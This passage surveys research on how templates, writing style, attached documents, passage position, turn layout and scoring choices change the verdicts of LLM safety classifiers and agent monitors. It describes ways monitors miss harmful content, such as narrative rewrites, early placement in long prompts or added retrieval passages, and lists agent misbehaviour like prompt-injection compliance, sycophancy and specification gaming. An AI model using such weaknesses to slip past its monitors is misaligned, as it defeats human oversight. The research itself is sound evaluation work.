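*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) includes a full safety classification prompt with 13 categories, ranging from copyright violations to cyberattacks. The categories come before the conversation, so the model can use the policy when it encodes the conversation, and the operator can reuse the policy's stored states for other conversations.

Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, was an early classifier with this design. It is a Llama model fine-tuned to classify both users' prompts and other models' answers. Because the policy is part of its input, an operator can replace the categories without retraining the model. Some later classifiers, including Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, lack this option.

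Software can take the verdict from the text or calculate a score from the probabilities of the labels. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, use this formula for Llama Guard 4:

score = p(unsafe) / (p(unsafe) + p(safe))

The operator then chooses a cutoff. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", and Pramod and colleagues count half of that label's probability as unsafe. Two operators who treat the label differently can get different decisions from the same output.

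### What a different template changes

A safety classifier is trained with one template, so a different one might make it less accurate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested five classifiers with seven templates, including those of competing classifiers and a minimal generic one. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%, and classifiers that were more accurate overall also tended to vary less. These figures measure accuracy, not how often individual verdicts flipped.

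The template can matter more when it has to specify which part of the conversation the classifier should judge. Many classifiers use the same template to check both a user's prompt and the answer. A harmful prompt might influence the verdict on a harmless answer, such as a refusal.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested this with 250 safe answers. They attached each answer once to a safe prompt and once to an unsafe one, and had the classifiers judge only the answer. The table shows how much the share of answers classified as unsafe rose with the unsafe prompt:

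| Classifier | Separate templates for prompts and answers | Increase in "unsafe" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | no | 42.4 points |
| WildGuard | no | 30.8 points |
| Llama Guard 3 | no | 20.8 points |
| Granite Guardian | no | 14.0 points |
| Llama Guard 4 | no | 13.2 points |
| NemoGuard | yes | 0.4 points |
| ShieldGemma | yes | 0.0 points |

The two classifiers with separate templates were almost unaffected. ShieldGemma's result is weak evidence because it labels few answers unsafe anyway, but NemoGuard's is stronger because it is a fairly accurate classifier. The models also differ in training, so the comparison does not isolate the template's effect. Qwen3Guard had the largest increase here even though its accuracy was nearly constant across seven templates, so passing one robustness test is little evidence that a classifier will pass another.

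Developers who use a general-purpose model as a safety judge have to write its instructions themselves. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared sets of instructions with the same meaning. The set that described the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist" produced more verdicts of "harmful" in all four conditions than the others, which used phrases such as "senior AI safety evaluator". The study used mainly one judge and had no correct labels to compare against, so it can't show which wording was more accurate. It does show that a published rate of harmful answers depends partly on the wording of the judge's instructions.

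### The style of the answer

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested whether four classifiers from 2024 were sensitive to writing style. They took 100 answers, half of them unsafe, and had a language model rewrite each as bullet points, as formal news and as a narrative. People then labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels, and agreed with them at least 99% of the time. The table shows how many of the 50 unsafe answers each classifier missed:

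| Classifier | Original | Bullet points | News | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With the narrative style, the share of unsafe answers missed rose by 24 percentage points for the HarmBench classifier, 20 for ShieldGemma and 10 for WildGuard. (The paper's text gives WildGuard's rise as 12 points, but its table shows a rise from 2% to 12%.) Bullet points improved the accuracy of all four classifiers by only one or two answers out of 100, which could easily be chance.

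The same three classifiers also raised fewer false alarms with the narrative style. The HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged 7 of the 50 safe answers instead of 11. The style seems to have made these classifiers more likely to answer "safe" whether or not the answer was safe. WildGuard missed six times as many unsafe answers, but its accuracy fell only from 93% to 91% because it also raised fewer false alarms. By contrast, Llama Guard 3's false alarms rose from 6 to 9.

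These rewrites changed wording as well as layout, and the classifiers are now old. *Style Over Substance* (September 2026) found a similar weakness with a much smaller change. Adding one sentence that did not affect an answer's content changed 8–20% of safety verdicts for particular judges, including a classifier in practical use. Different judges had different weaknesses, so studies that use different judges can reach different conclusions about a model's safety. Verdicts changed least under the shortest rubric, which dealt only with content.

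Most research on classifier robustness concerns deliberate attacks. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) argues that ordinary differences in phrasing deserve attention first, because a classifier that can't handle them is unlikely to withstand an attack.

### Choosing the safer of two answers

Some safety evaluations compare two models by having a judge pick the safer answer to each prompt. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 general-purpose judges on this task, using 2,303 pairs of answers about subjects such as misinformation and self-harm and allowing ties. The judges, all now several generations old, came from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families.

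The researchers tested position bias in two ways. In one test, both answers were identical, so the correct verdict was always a tie. In the other, the answers came from different models, and the researchers measured how far swapping the order shifted a model's win rate. The table shows the position each judge favoured and the size of the effect in percentage points:

| Judge | Identical answers | Answers from different models |
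|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | second, 11 | second, 29 |
| GPT-4o mini | first, 1 | second, 23 |
| Llama 3 70B | first, 9 | first, 18 |
| GPT-4o | none | second, 15 |
| Llama 3 8B | first, 64 | first, 4 |
| Command R | second, 36 | none |

GPT-4o showed no preference between identical answers, but order shifted its results by 15 points when the answers differed. Command R showed the opposite pattern. A test with identical answers therefore does not reliably predict how a judge will behave in real comparisons. Random variation explains little of the larger shifts, because repeated runs were nearly identical for most judges and varied by 3.1–5.7% for the other three.

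Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also added surface features irrelevant to safety. When two answers were otherwise identical, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the one with a stock apology by 97 points. Models often apologise when they refuse harmful requests, so the judge may have learned to associate apologies with safety. When the answers came from different models, the apology shifted GPT-4 Turbo's results by 15 points. A made-up source lowered a model's win rate by up to 8 points, while longer wording with the same meaning had little effect.

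Judges that agreed more often with human raters were not necessarily less sensitive to these features. If most safe answers in a test set contain an apology, a judge can score well by detecting apologies. Larger models were not consistently more robust either.

### Harmless documents in the prompt

Many chatbots search for relevant documents and add them to the user's question before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A safety classifier may then receive the question with the documents attached. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding the documents changes the classifier's verdict. The study used three versions of Llama Guard, and two of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models with the same kind of classification prompt.

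The researchers took 6,795 harmful questions and attached five passages from Wikipedia to each. The classifiers judged the questions with and without the passages. They also judged 54,179 answers in the same way, with each answer kept identical and only the question changed:

| | Judging questions | Judging answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across classifiers | 3–24% | 5–15% |
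| Flips that undid a correct verdict | 72% | 64% |

The researchers got the last figure for answers by checking a sample of 150 flips by hand. The passages raised the classifiers' miss rate for harmful questions by an average of 7.3 percentage points.

The documents add content as well as changing the layout, so this is not a pure format effect. They can sometimes help, for example by explaining a term in the question or showing where part of an answer came from, and about a third of the flips corrected a mistake. But every question was harmful with or without the passages, so a classifier that stopped flagging one had made an error.

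Length was probably not the main cause of the flips, because a single passage changed many verdicts and more passages caused few additional flips. More passages did make some classifiers' flips more harmful. As the number of passages attached to a question rose from one to ten, the share of Llama Guard 4's flips that undid a correct verdict rose from 55% to 95%. Relevance was not the main cause either, because random passages reduced the flip rate by only 1.4–2.6 points for four of the five classifiers when they judged answers.

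A classifier's stability also depended on whether it was judging questions or answers. Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate on questions, at 24%, but was the most stable of the three Llama Guards on answers. The smaller gpt-oss model was the second most stable on questions but the least stable on answers, where it flipped about 15% of its verdicts. A messaging service that attaches its fraud guidelines to every message therefore has to test the classifier with those guidelines attached and on the kind of text it will judge.

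### The position of the decisive passage

Lek and colleagues placed a single unsafe passage at the beginning, middle or end of a prompt and added increasing amounts of harmless filler. Several classifiers did much worse when the passage came early in a long prompt. The paper plots each classifier's F1 score relative to its own best result, so the curves show how sensitive each classifier is to position but not which is most accurate.

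Lek and colleagues attribute the problem to models processing text from left to right. That can't be the whole explanation, because the final position can attend to the entire prompt in every version. The distance between the passage and the verdict may also matter, and so may a tendency to rely on the most recent text.

The researchers propose an alternative classifier, LLaDA-Guard, built on the diffusion model LLaDA, which isn't limited to working from left to right. It estimates how probable the text is under each label, safe or unsafe, and chooses the label that makes the text more probable. Its accuracy stayed close to its best wherever the passage appeared. But LLaDA-Guard differs from the other classifiers in training and scoring as well as architecture, so the comparison does not show which difference helped.

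Another experiment suggests that existing classifiers depend heavily on short phrases. Lek and colleagues revealed each prompt from left to right in steps of 10% and recorded the probability of "unsafe" after each step. With the existing classifiers, the probability often jumped from low to nearly 1 when one phrase appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's estimate changed more gradually.

A monitor that reads a finished log all at once could have the same difficulty with a harmful command near the start. A monitor that runs after every step may avoid much of this difficulty, because each new action is at the end of the prompt when the monitor first judges it.

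### Transcripts divided into turns

The monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested run in this step-by-step way. Their benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents and covers two kinds of misuse. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each seem innocent. In a prompt injection attack, the agent follows a malicious instruction contained in something it reads, such as an email.

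An agent's transcript includes messages from the user, the agent and its tools, but the templates of Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard accept only alternating user and assistant turns. Llama Guard 4 produces an error if given anything else. Qwen3Guard silently drops the tool messages, so an operator could get a verdict on an incomplete transcript without knowing it.

The researchers therefore converted each transcript to the accepted format. They put tool output in labeled user turns and merged consecutive messages from the same side into one turn. To check whether merging affected the verdicts, they also tried giving every message its own turn, with neutral filler turns in between.

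They compared the two versions by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Changing from folded to separate turns had these effects:

| Classifier | Decomposition attacks | Prompt injection attacks |
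|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.000 | −0.012 |
| Qwen3Guard | +0.014 | −0.019 |

Each comparison used 300 transcripts, and the researchers consider none of the differences material. Replacing Llama Guard 4's standard category list with one written for the benchmark also made little difference. The classifier's AUC rose from 0.913 to 0.928 on decomposition attacks and fell from 0.803 to 0.802 on injections.

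This is good evidence that turn boundaries have little effect on how well these classifiers rank transcripts, but verdicts at a fixed cutoff can change even when the ranking doesn't. A small change in AUC can also mean a larger change in the share of attacks caught at a particular cutoff. When Pramod and colleagues allowed at most 10% false alarms, the new category list raised the share of decomposition attacks caught from 83% to 90%, and of injections from 49% to 52%.

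Changing the question put to the monitor affected its performance far more than changing the layout. Google's Gemma 4 26B read the transcript so far and rated either the malicious intent of the conversation or the agent's latest action. For injections, the AUC was 0.521 when it rated the conversation and 0.985 when it rated the action. The harmless transcripts in this test also contained a malicious instruction, which the agent ignored, so rating the conversation could not separate them from the harmful ones. Monitors that rated the conversation also tended to treat the agent's refusals as suspicious, and most models gave refusals an average score of at least 8 out of 10.

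### Scores that software misreads

A small software setting also hurt monitoring performance far more than the division into turns did. With its default chat template, Qwen3.6 27B wrote out its reasoning before giving a score and used up its token limit, so the software found no score and recorded the lowest level of suspicion. On decomposition attacks, one monitor's AUC was 0.500 (chance level) with this setting and 0.967 with reasoning turned off, on the same prompts and transcripts. The monitor appeared to be working, but it produced only 10 different score values instead of 303, a visible sign of the problem.

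Whole-number scores can make a monitor miss attacks because they allow only a few cutoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated suspicion from 1 to 10 and had an AUC of about 0.95 on decomposition attacks. But a cutoff of 9 flagged around 14% of harmless transcripts, more than the 10% allowed, so the researchers had to use a cutoff of 10, which caught only 55% of the attacks. For the open models, they averaged five scores for each message, which allowed finer cutoffs. GPT-5.6 Luna also gave single whole-number scores but still caught about 96% of the attacks, so the problem depends on how a model spreads its scores over the scale.

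### Verdicts with quoted evidence

An operator may want a monitor to quote the passage that justifies its verdict. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how this requirement affects the verdict, using 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, each paired with an acceptable response to the same task. The 22 monitors gave only a yes-or-no verdict under one version of the prompt, and under the other they also had to quote evidence whenever they found misbehaviour.

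The effect depended on the kind of misbehaviour:

- **Safety and permission violations**, such as complying with a harmful request. Monitors missed noticeably fewer cases when they had to quote evidence, but false alarms rose sharply.
- **Sycophancy and bias**, such as changing a correct answer to match a hint from the user. Quoting evidence helped little, and the monitors continued to miss many cases while raising few false alarms.
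- **Specification gaming**, meaning that a model exploits a loophole to appear successful. Quoting evidence tended to make the differences between monitors larger.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the requirement encourages monitors to read too much into suspicious text that is easy to quote. Sycophancy is often spread over a whole response, so no single passage proves it. The wording of the requirement may also contribute, since it calls for evidence only when the verdict is misbehaviour, which draws attention to that verdict.

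The requirement therefore works partly like a lower cutoff, catching more real violations but also causing more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many flagged cases people can review. Similarly, examples in the prompt often reduced misses only by causing many more false alarms.

The quotations may also be unreliable. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 safety classifiers on prompts, final responses and the reasoning that models write before they respond. The classifiers had trouble extracting the passages that supported their verdicts, and reasoning was substantially harder for them to judge than prompts or responses. A reviewer who checks only the quoted passage could therefore miss the text that makes a transcript unsafe, even when the monitor was right to flag it.

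## Measuring format effects and what they do to error rates

A format change that alters fewer than 2% of a monitor's verdicts can triple the number of harmful transcripts it misses. The same number of verdicts can also change purely by chance. To interpret a flip rate (the share of verdicts that change), an experimenter therefore has to know how much of it is random and how many verdicts changed from harmful to harmless or the reverse.

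### Several renderings at once

There are two common ways to extend the flip rate from two renderings to K renderings of n records:

pairwise flip rate = average over records of (pairs of renderings with different verdicts) / (K(K − 1) / 2)

any-flip rate = (number of records with at least two different verdicts) / n

Suppose a judge reads the reported message in four renderings and answers "scam" three times and "legitimate" once. Three of the six pairs of answers disagree, so the message counts as 0.5 flips under the first measure and 1 flip under the second.

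The any-flip rate, the share of records whose verdict changes under at least one of K alternative renderings, can't fall as K grows, because adding a rendering doesn't undo earlier flips. If each of four alternatives independently flips 5% of the original verdicts, the any-flip rate is 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%. With 20 alternatives it is 64%. But if the same 5% of borderline records flip every time, the rate stays at 5%. Any-flip rates are therefore comparable only between studies that use the same K.

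*Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) measured the any-flip rate of 18 models that process both text and images, using six orders per question. The study shuffled the answer options, passages, documents or images. The average any-flip rate ranged from 24% to 50%, depending on what was shuffled. The steadiest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed its answer to 13.4% of questions.

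The spread between the best and worst rendering can't shrink as K grows. For the Gemini models, average accuracy was 62.9% with a single order, 67.4% with the best order for each question and 58.0% with the worst.

### The noise floor

The noise floor is the flip rate between identical copies of a prompt. Paruchuri and colleagues subtract it before attributing flips to order, much as Kim and colleagues did for reversed scales:

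order effect = any-flip rate over K orders − any-flip rate over K identical copies

At temperature zero, Gemini 3 Flash changed its answer to 21% of one set of medical questions when the order of the evidence varied and to 15% when the same prompt was repeated, so only 6 percentage points are attributable to order. The effect of order was much easier to isolate in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), which tested four small open judges. Repeating a prompt changed none of 100 verdicts, while swapping the two candidates changed between 19 and 47.

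Commercial judges differ widely in how often they change their verdicts when a comparison is repeated. *Pinned and Still Unstable* ran four of them ten times on the same comparisons, with a fixed model version and a temperature of zero. The pairwise flip rate ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to as much as 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. One suspected cause of the flips is that providers process requests in batches, which can slightly change the arithmetic.

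These random flips were concentrated in a few close cases. On one benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a flip rate of 4.9% overall but about 40% on the comparisons where its judgment flipped at least once, which implies that those comparisons made up about 12% of the total. A format change is also most likely to matter in close cases, so a researcher who runs each rendering only once can easily mistake a random flip for a format effect, or the reverse.

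*The Coin Flip Judge?* gives higher figures, but they measure how much verdicts vary across repeated runs. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compared two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of runs differed from the most common verdict. On one question 56% did, which is possible because a tie counts as a third verdict. At a temperature of 0, the averages were 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

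If 14% of runs go against the majority and only two verdicts are possible, two random runs disagree about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86), so the study's figure is lower than a pairwise flip rate would be. But the figure includes position bias as well as noise, because the order of the two answers varied at random between runs.

The study also compared two prompt templates with the same meaning, using 10 questions and 20 runs per template. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. Chance probably explains only one or two of these, since a majority of 20 runs matched the majority of all 50 about 97% of the time. Still, ten questions are too few for a reliable estimate, and one template added step-by-step instructions.

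### Splitting the variation

Larger experiments can estimate several sources of variation together. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adapts a method from research on educational and psychological tests. For one judge and an average over N items, V renderings and R repeats, the main terms are:

Var(average) = σ²ᵢₜₑₘ / N + σ²ᵣₑₙdₑᵣᵢₙg / V + σ²ᵢₜₑₘ×ᵣₑₙdₑᵣᵢₙg / (N × V) + σ²ᵣₑₚₑₐₜ / (N × V × R)

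The rendering term measures how much a format makes the judge stricter or more lenient overall. The interaction between item and rendering measures how much that effect varies from item to item.

Adding more items reduces every source of error except the variation between renderings. Suppose a judge flags 10% of messages on average, and this share has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between renderings. With 100,000 messages in one rendering, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.1 points. But the uncertainty about the judge's average across renderings is still about 2 points, however many messages the operator adds.

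Messing applied the method to three judges that rated 141 answers for safety. Prompt wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, but the interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4%. A wording that makes one judge stricter can make another more lenient, so the effects largely cancel in the average. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8%. The prompts varied in wording but not in answer format, so these percentages don't apply directly to a change from JSON to YAML.

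### Stable verdicts and good decisions

Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, start with two judges that each choose candidate A half the time. The first chooses at random on every call. The second always chooses A under half of the prompts and always chooses B under the other half. Repeating a prompt exposes the first judge's randomness, and changing the prompt exposes the second judge's dependence on wording. The difference between two probabilities separates them:

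prompt effect = P(two calls disagree, prompts drawn at random) − P(two calls disagree, same prompt)

For the first judge this is 50% − 50% = 0, and for the second it is 0.5 − 0 = 50%.

With few repeats, a simple estimate of this effect is too high, because random differences between small samples look like differences between prompts. Feng and colleagues tested each of K prompts in both candidate orders, with R calls in each order. The average excess is then

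excess = (K − 1) / (2KR) × P(two identical calls disagree)

They confirmed this by giving a judge identical prompts under different labels, so the true prompt effect was zero. The simple estimate was 0.041, while the corrected one was −0.005. Qwen3.6 also appeared more sensitive to wording than Gemma 3 under the simple estimate (0.025 against 0.019), but less sensitive after the correction (0.005 against 0.018).

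Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 made Qwen3.6 more consistent across identical calls but more sensitive to the prompt. The probability that two identical calls disagreed fell from 35% to 0.6%, while the prompt effect rose from 0.011 to 0.054. At temperature zero, the model picks the more probable verdict, so if one prompt gives "scam" a probability of 60% and another gives it 40%, the first always produces "scam" and the second always produces "legitimate". An operator who tests only repeated calls would conclude that the judge had become more reliable and miss the larger prompt effect.

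The experiment tested rewordings, not changes between data formats. But one group of prompts used the same five sentences in 12 orders, and the prompt effect rose there too.

Feng and colleagues then tested whether the steadier calls led to better decisions. Each decision came from four votes, two in each candidate order. Lowering Qwen's temperature to zero raised the share of two-against-two ties from 19% to 39%, mostly because the judge chose whichever candidate came first. With the lower temperature, accuracy fell by 1.9 points if a tie meant no decision and rose by 8.0 points if a coin toss settled ties. Neither change was clearly different from zero, but the two changes clearly differed from each other.

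Wrong decisions fell by 12.8 points when ties counted as no decision. That could help a messaging service that sends undecided cases to a human reviewer, but not one that delivers every message it hasn't blocked.

### Changes that should alter the verdict

A judge that always answers "safe" never flips, and if 1% of transcripts are harmful, it is also right 99% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, exposes the problem:

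κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For this judge, κ = (0.99 − 0.99) / (1 − 0.99) = 0. *Reliability without Validity* found a milder version of the same fault in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-8B, which both had a reliability above 0.95 when repeating the same comparisons but also had a strong position bias.

A useful test therefore includes changes that should alter the verdict as well as changes that should not. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that generates both kinds. It adds blank lines, extra spaces or indentation, which should leave the score unchanged, and rewrites responses so that the correct label is reversed. It also sends the judge identical copies.

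They tried it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. FORTRESS covers threats to national security and public safety, HarmBench covers harmful content, and PERSUADE consists of student essays scored from 1 to 6. The table shows how often the judges gave the expected score, averaged over the four:

| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout changes (range of three) | 72.5–82.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 35.0–52.5% |
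| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Identical copies | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| Reversed label | 50.0% | 63.3% | not tested |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes generally do more harm than paraphrases, but their results on identical copies weaken that conclusion. On PERSUADE, the judges did no better with identical copies than with most of the layout changes, so layout can't explain the low scores. On HarmBench, they did 6 to 18 points worse with layout changes than with copies, which suggests that layout has an effect, but each test had only about ten items.

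The reversed labels are a greater concern for safety work because the judges gave the expected verdict for only half of them on FORTRESS. In another test, the researchers edited 16 transcripts of AI agents to introduce violations. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11, and the other three judges caught 14 each. When the researchers instead edited transcripts to comply with the rubric, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 4 of 16, and the other judges wrongly flagged one each.

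### The reliability of a single verdict

An average flip rate doesn't identify which verdicts to distrust. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate the risk of error for each verdict by a panel of judges, without knowing the correct answers. They combine three signals:

- how uncertain the panel is overall
- how uncertain each judge is, and how far its confidence departs from what the other judges' responses predict
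- how much the verdict is likely to change if the candidates swap places or the rubric changes

Each signal becomes a percentile z between 0 and 1, and the risk score is

risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

A single percentile near 1 is enough to push the risk score close to 1. In one case, every judge on the panel chose answer A, but the correct label was B. A vote count would have ranked this verdict among the safest. The first two percentiles were unremarkable, at 0.65 and 0.48, but the third was almost exactly 1, which raised the risk score to 0.97.

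Averaged over five benchmarks, 14.7% of the verdicts in the lower-risk half were wrong, compared with 17.4% for the best of four simpler measures. Sensitivity can explain only part of this gain, because two of the benchmarks had no data on it. The third signal is also predicted from how close the case is and how the change affects the judges in general, so it doesn't require the particular verdict to have flipped.

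### Misses and false alarms

For a safety monitor, the direction of a flip matters as much as its frequency. For judges that look for bias in text, *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) counts verdicts that change from "no bias" to "bias" separately from those that change the other way. A monitor's flips from "harmful" to "safe" should likewise be counted separately from its flips from "safe" to "harmful", and determining which flips are errors requires correct labels.

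Here is an invented example. A monitor reads 100,000 transcripts, 1,000 of them harmful, in one of two renderings:

| | Rendering A | Rendering B |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 5% | 15% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.5% |
| Harmful transcripts missed | 50 | 150 |
| Harmless transcripts flagged | 990 | 495 |
| All transcripts flagged | 1,940 | 1,345 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 99.4% |

Rendering B is more accurate but misses three times as many harmful transcripts. The flip rate between the two renderings is low, between 0.6% and 1.7%. At least 595 verdicts must differ (100 on harmful transcripts and 495 on harmless ones), and at most 1,685 would differ if the two renderings never produced the same error.

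Switching from rendering A to rendering B adds 100 misses and avoids 495 false alarms, so A is better if one miss is worse than about five false alarms. This ratio depends on how common harmful transcripts are. If only 100 of the 100,000 transcripts were harmful, the switch would add 10 misses and avoid about 500 false alarms, so A would be better only if one miss were worse than about 50 false alarms.

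### A threshold set on another rendering

Suppose an operator sets a monitor to flag transcripts with a suspicion score of at least 0.80 in format A, and a software update then changes the format to B. If B lowers every score by 0.05, the monitor now flags only transcripts that would have scored at least 0.85 in format A. It misses more harmful transcripts and raises fewer false alarms, as in the table.

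The ranking of the transcripts and the AUC stay the same in this case. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 would restore the original error rates. But if the new format makes the scores of harmful and harmless transcripts overlap more, the operator may have to accept more misses, more false alarms or both.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a confidence threshold for answering questions transfers from one format to another, though it used science questions and varied the prompt template. Llama-3.1-8B had an error rate of 7.7% with the template used to set the threshold and 9.9% with a more formal template.

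With a template that asked for reasoning, the error rate fell to 4.3%, but the model answered only 52.5% of the questions. The old threshold was too strict, and a new one would have let the model answer 64.0% with an error rate of 7.5%. For a Qwen model, the same template made the old threshold too lax, so an operator can't apply a standard correction for a new template.

The false-alarm rate can change a lot even when comparisons between models stay the same. In *HALLMARK* (2026), which tested models that verify citations, a terser prompt cut GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate from 58.0% to 21.2%, but the ranking of the models hardly changed across the prompts.

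Thresholds also transfer poorly to new material. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on one image dataset, but they produced an average rate of 16–17% on another. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail based on text similarity, whose threshold had produced no false alarms among 192 harmless replies from each of two models. With new request templates and source formats, the same threshold flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. Both the templates and the formats changed, so the study can't separate their effects.

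A small random sample would probably not reveal such a shift in the miss rate. In the invented example, 1,000 random transcripts would contain about 10 harmful ones, and the monitor would miss an average of 0.5 with rendering A and 1.5 with rendering B. With 500 transcripts already known to be harmful, it would miss an average of 25 with A and 75 with B.

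## Ways to make judgments depend less on format and order

Writing every record in the same format and field order makes a judge model's verdicts repeatable with almost no extra computation, but the verdicts still depend on the format and order chosen. Averaging verdicts over several orders reduces that dependence, but the judge has to run once for each order. Changing the model's attention mechanism can remove the dependence on order, but not on format, and only operators who control the model can do this.

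### One fixed form

A canonical form is a single agreed rendering of each record. For the reported message, software could sort the keys alphabetically, standardise the spacing, and insert the result into a template that stays the same from call to call:

```
{"account_age_days": 12, "earlier_reports": 3,
 "message": "Hi, it's Anna. New number! Can you call me?",
 "sender_verified": false}
```

Equal records now produce identical text, so only random variation or a change to the model can alter the verdict.

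Sorting the fields alphabetically gives the judge the same order every time, but does not make it less sensitive to order. Suppose it would answer "scam" in 15 of the 24 possible orders and "legitimate" in the other 9, including alphabetical order. Sorting would then make the verdict "legitimate" every time, whereas before it depended on the order in which the fields arrived, and a test that compares repeated calls would find no problem. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, studied models that score several documents in one prompt. They note that fixing the order "selects one presentation-dependent output", and that the order in which a search system returned the documents was not consistently the best.

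The bias of a fixed field order, like that of any single rendering, doesn't average out over thousands of messages. Alphabetical order is also arbitrary. It puts `sender_verified` after the message, so a causal model encodes the message without that field, but renaming the key to `is_verified` would move it before the message. It is safer to test several orders on labelled records, keep the best one, and test again after any change to the keys. Sorting a list by its contents is also risky when an attacker can write an entry, as with the tool names described earlier.

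### Instructions about order

Adding a sentence to the prompt is nearly as easy, but telling judges to ignore the order of a rubric had almost no effect in the experiments described earlier. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested more elaborate instructions on a task where order should be irrelevant. Each prompt contained 2,000 short items, such as film reviews, 1,100 with one label and 900 with the other. The model had to work out each item's label and name the more common one.

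The items were easy because the researchers kept only those that two models had classified correctly one at a time. Even a model that classified only 90% of the items correctly, with independent errors, would name the wrong majority about once in a billion attempts.

All fifteen models still depended heavily on order. Each model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between the best and worst of seven arrangements of the same items, and for some models by about 90. Models generally did best when the majority items came first, and more than half did worst when those items were in the middle. Chance inflates these gaps somewhat, because each model had only about 30 runs per arrangement and the gaps compare the two extremes, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 40 points.

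They then tried three other prompts on three of the models:

- **A hint** stressed that the model should process every item and not rely on a subset.
- **A suggested strategy** added that it could work through the items in groups and sum the counts.
- **Self-prompting** had the model write its own instructions first and then follow them.

None of these improved accuracy consistently, and large gaps between arrangements remained. The hint was about skipped items, so the experiment doesn't test an instruction to disregard order.

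The models' written reasoning suggests why the hint failed. In 72% of the 222 wrong-answer traces the researchers read, the model mainly mentioned consecutive items from the beginning and typically stopped within the first 200. The standard prompt already included an instruction to evaluate every item. Written reasoning can leave out part of what a model computes, but this pattern is consistent with the advantage of putting the majority first.

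For a task like this, a program can take over the part that depends on order by sending each item to the model separately and counting the labels itself. Chen and colleagues suggested this but did not test it. It takes 2,000 calls instead of one, and it doesn't suit a judgment that depends on how the items relate, such as whether ten harmless-looking requests add up to an attack.

### Averaging over orders

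An operator can also run the judge on several orders and average the probabilities of each verdict. For a prompt with n reorderable parts, such as fields or answer options, the full average is

p̄(v) = (1 / n!) × Σ_π p(v | π)

where π runs through all n! orders and p(v | π) is the probability of verdict v under that order. The result can't depend on the order in which the parts arrived, because the sum includes every order anyway. Two candidates need two calls and four fields need 24, but ten fields would need 3,628,800.

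A Latin square takes much less computation because it uses only n orders for n parts, chosen so that each part appears exactly once in each position. Rotating the list one step at a time produces such a square. The ten rubric orders that Xu and colleagues used to measure position bias form two Latin squares.

Suppose a judge has to choose between "scam", "spam" and "legitimate", and its probabilities depend on the order in which the prompt lists them. In this invented example, the six possible orders form two Latin squares:

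| Square | Order of the options | Scam | Spam | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | scam, spam, legitimate | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| A | spam, legitimate, scam | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| A | legitimate, scam, spam | 34% | 16% | 50% |
| B | scam, legitimate, spam | 54% | 10% | 36% |
| B | legitimate, spam, scam | 32% | 20% | 48% |
| B | spam, scam, legitimate | 46% | 30% | 24% |
| A | average of three | 38% | 22% | 40% |
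| B | average of three | 44% | 20% | 36% |
| Both | average of six | 41% | 21% | 38% |

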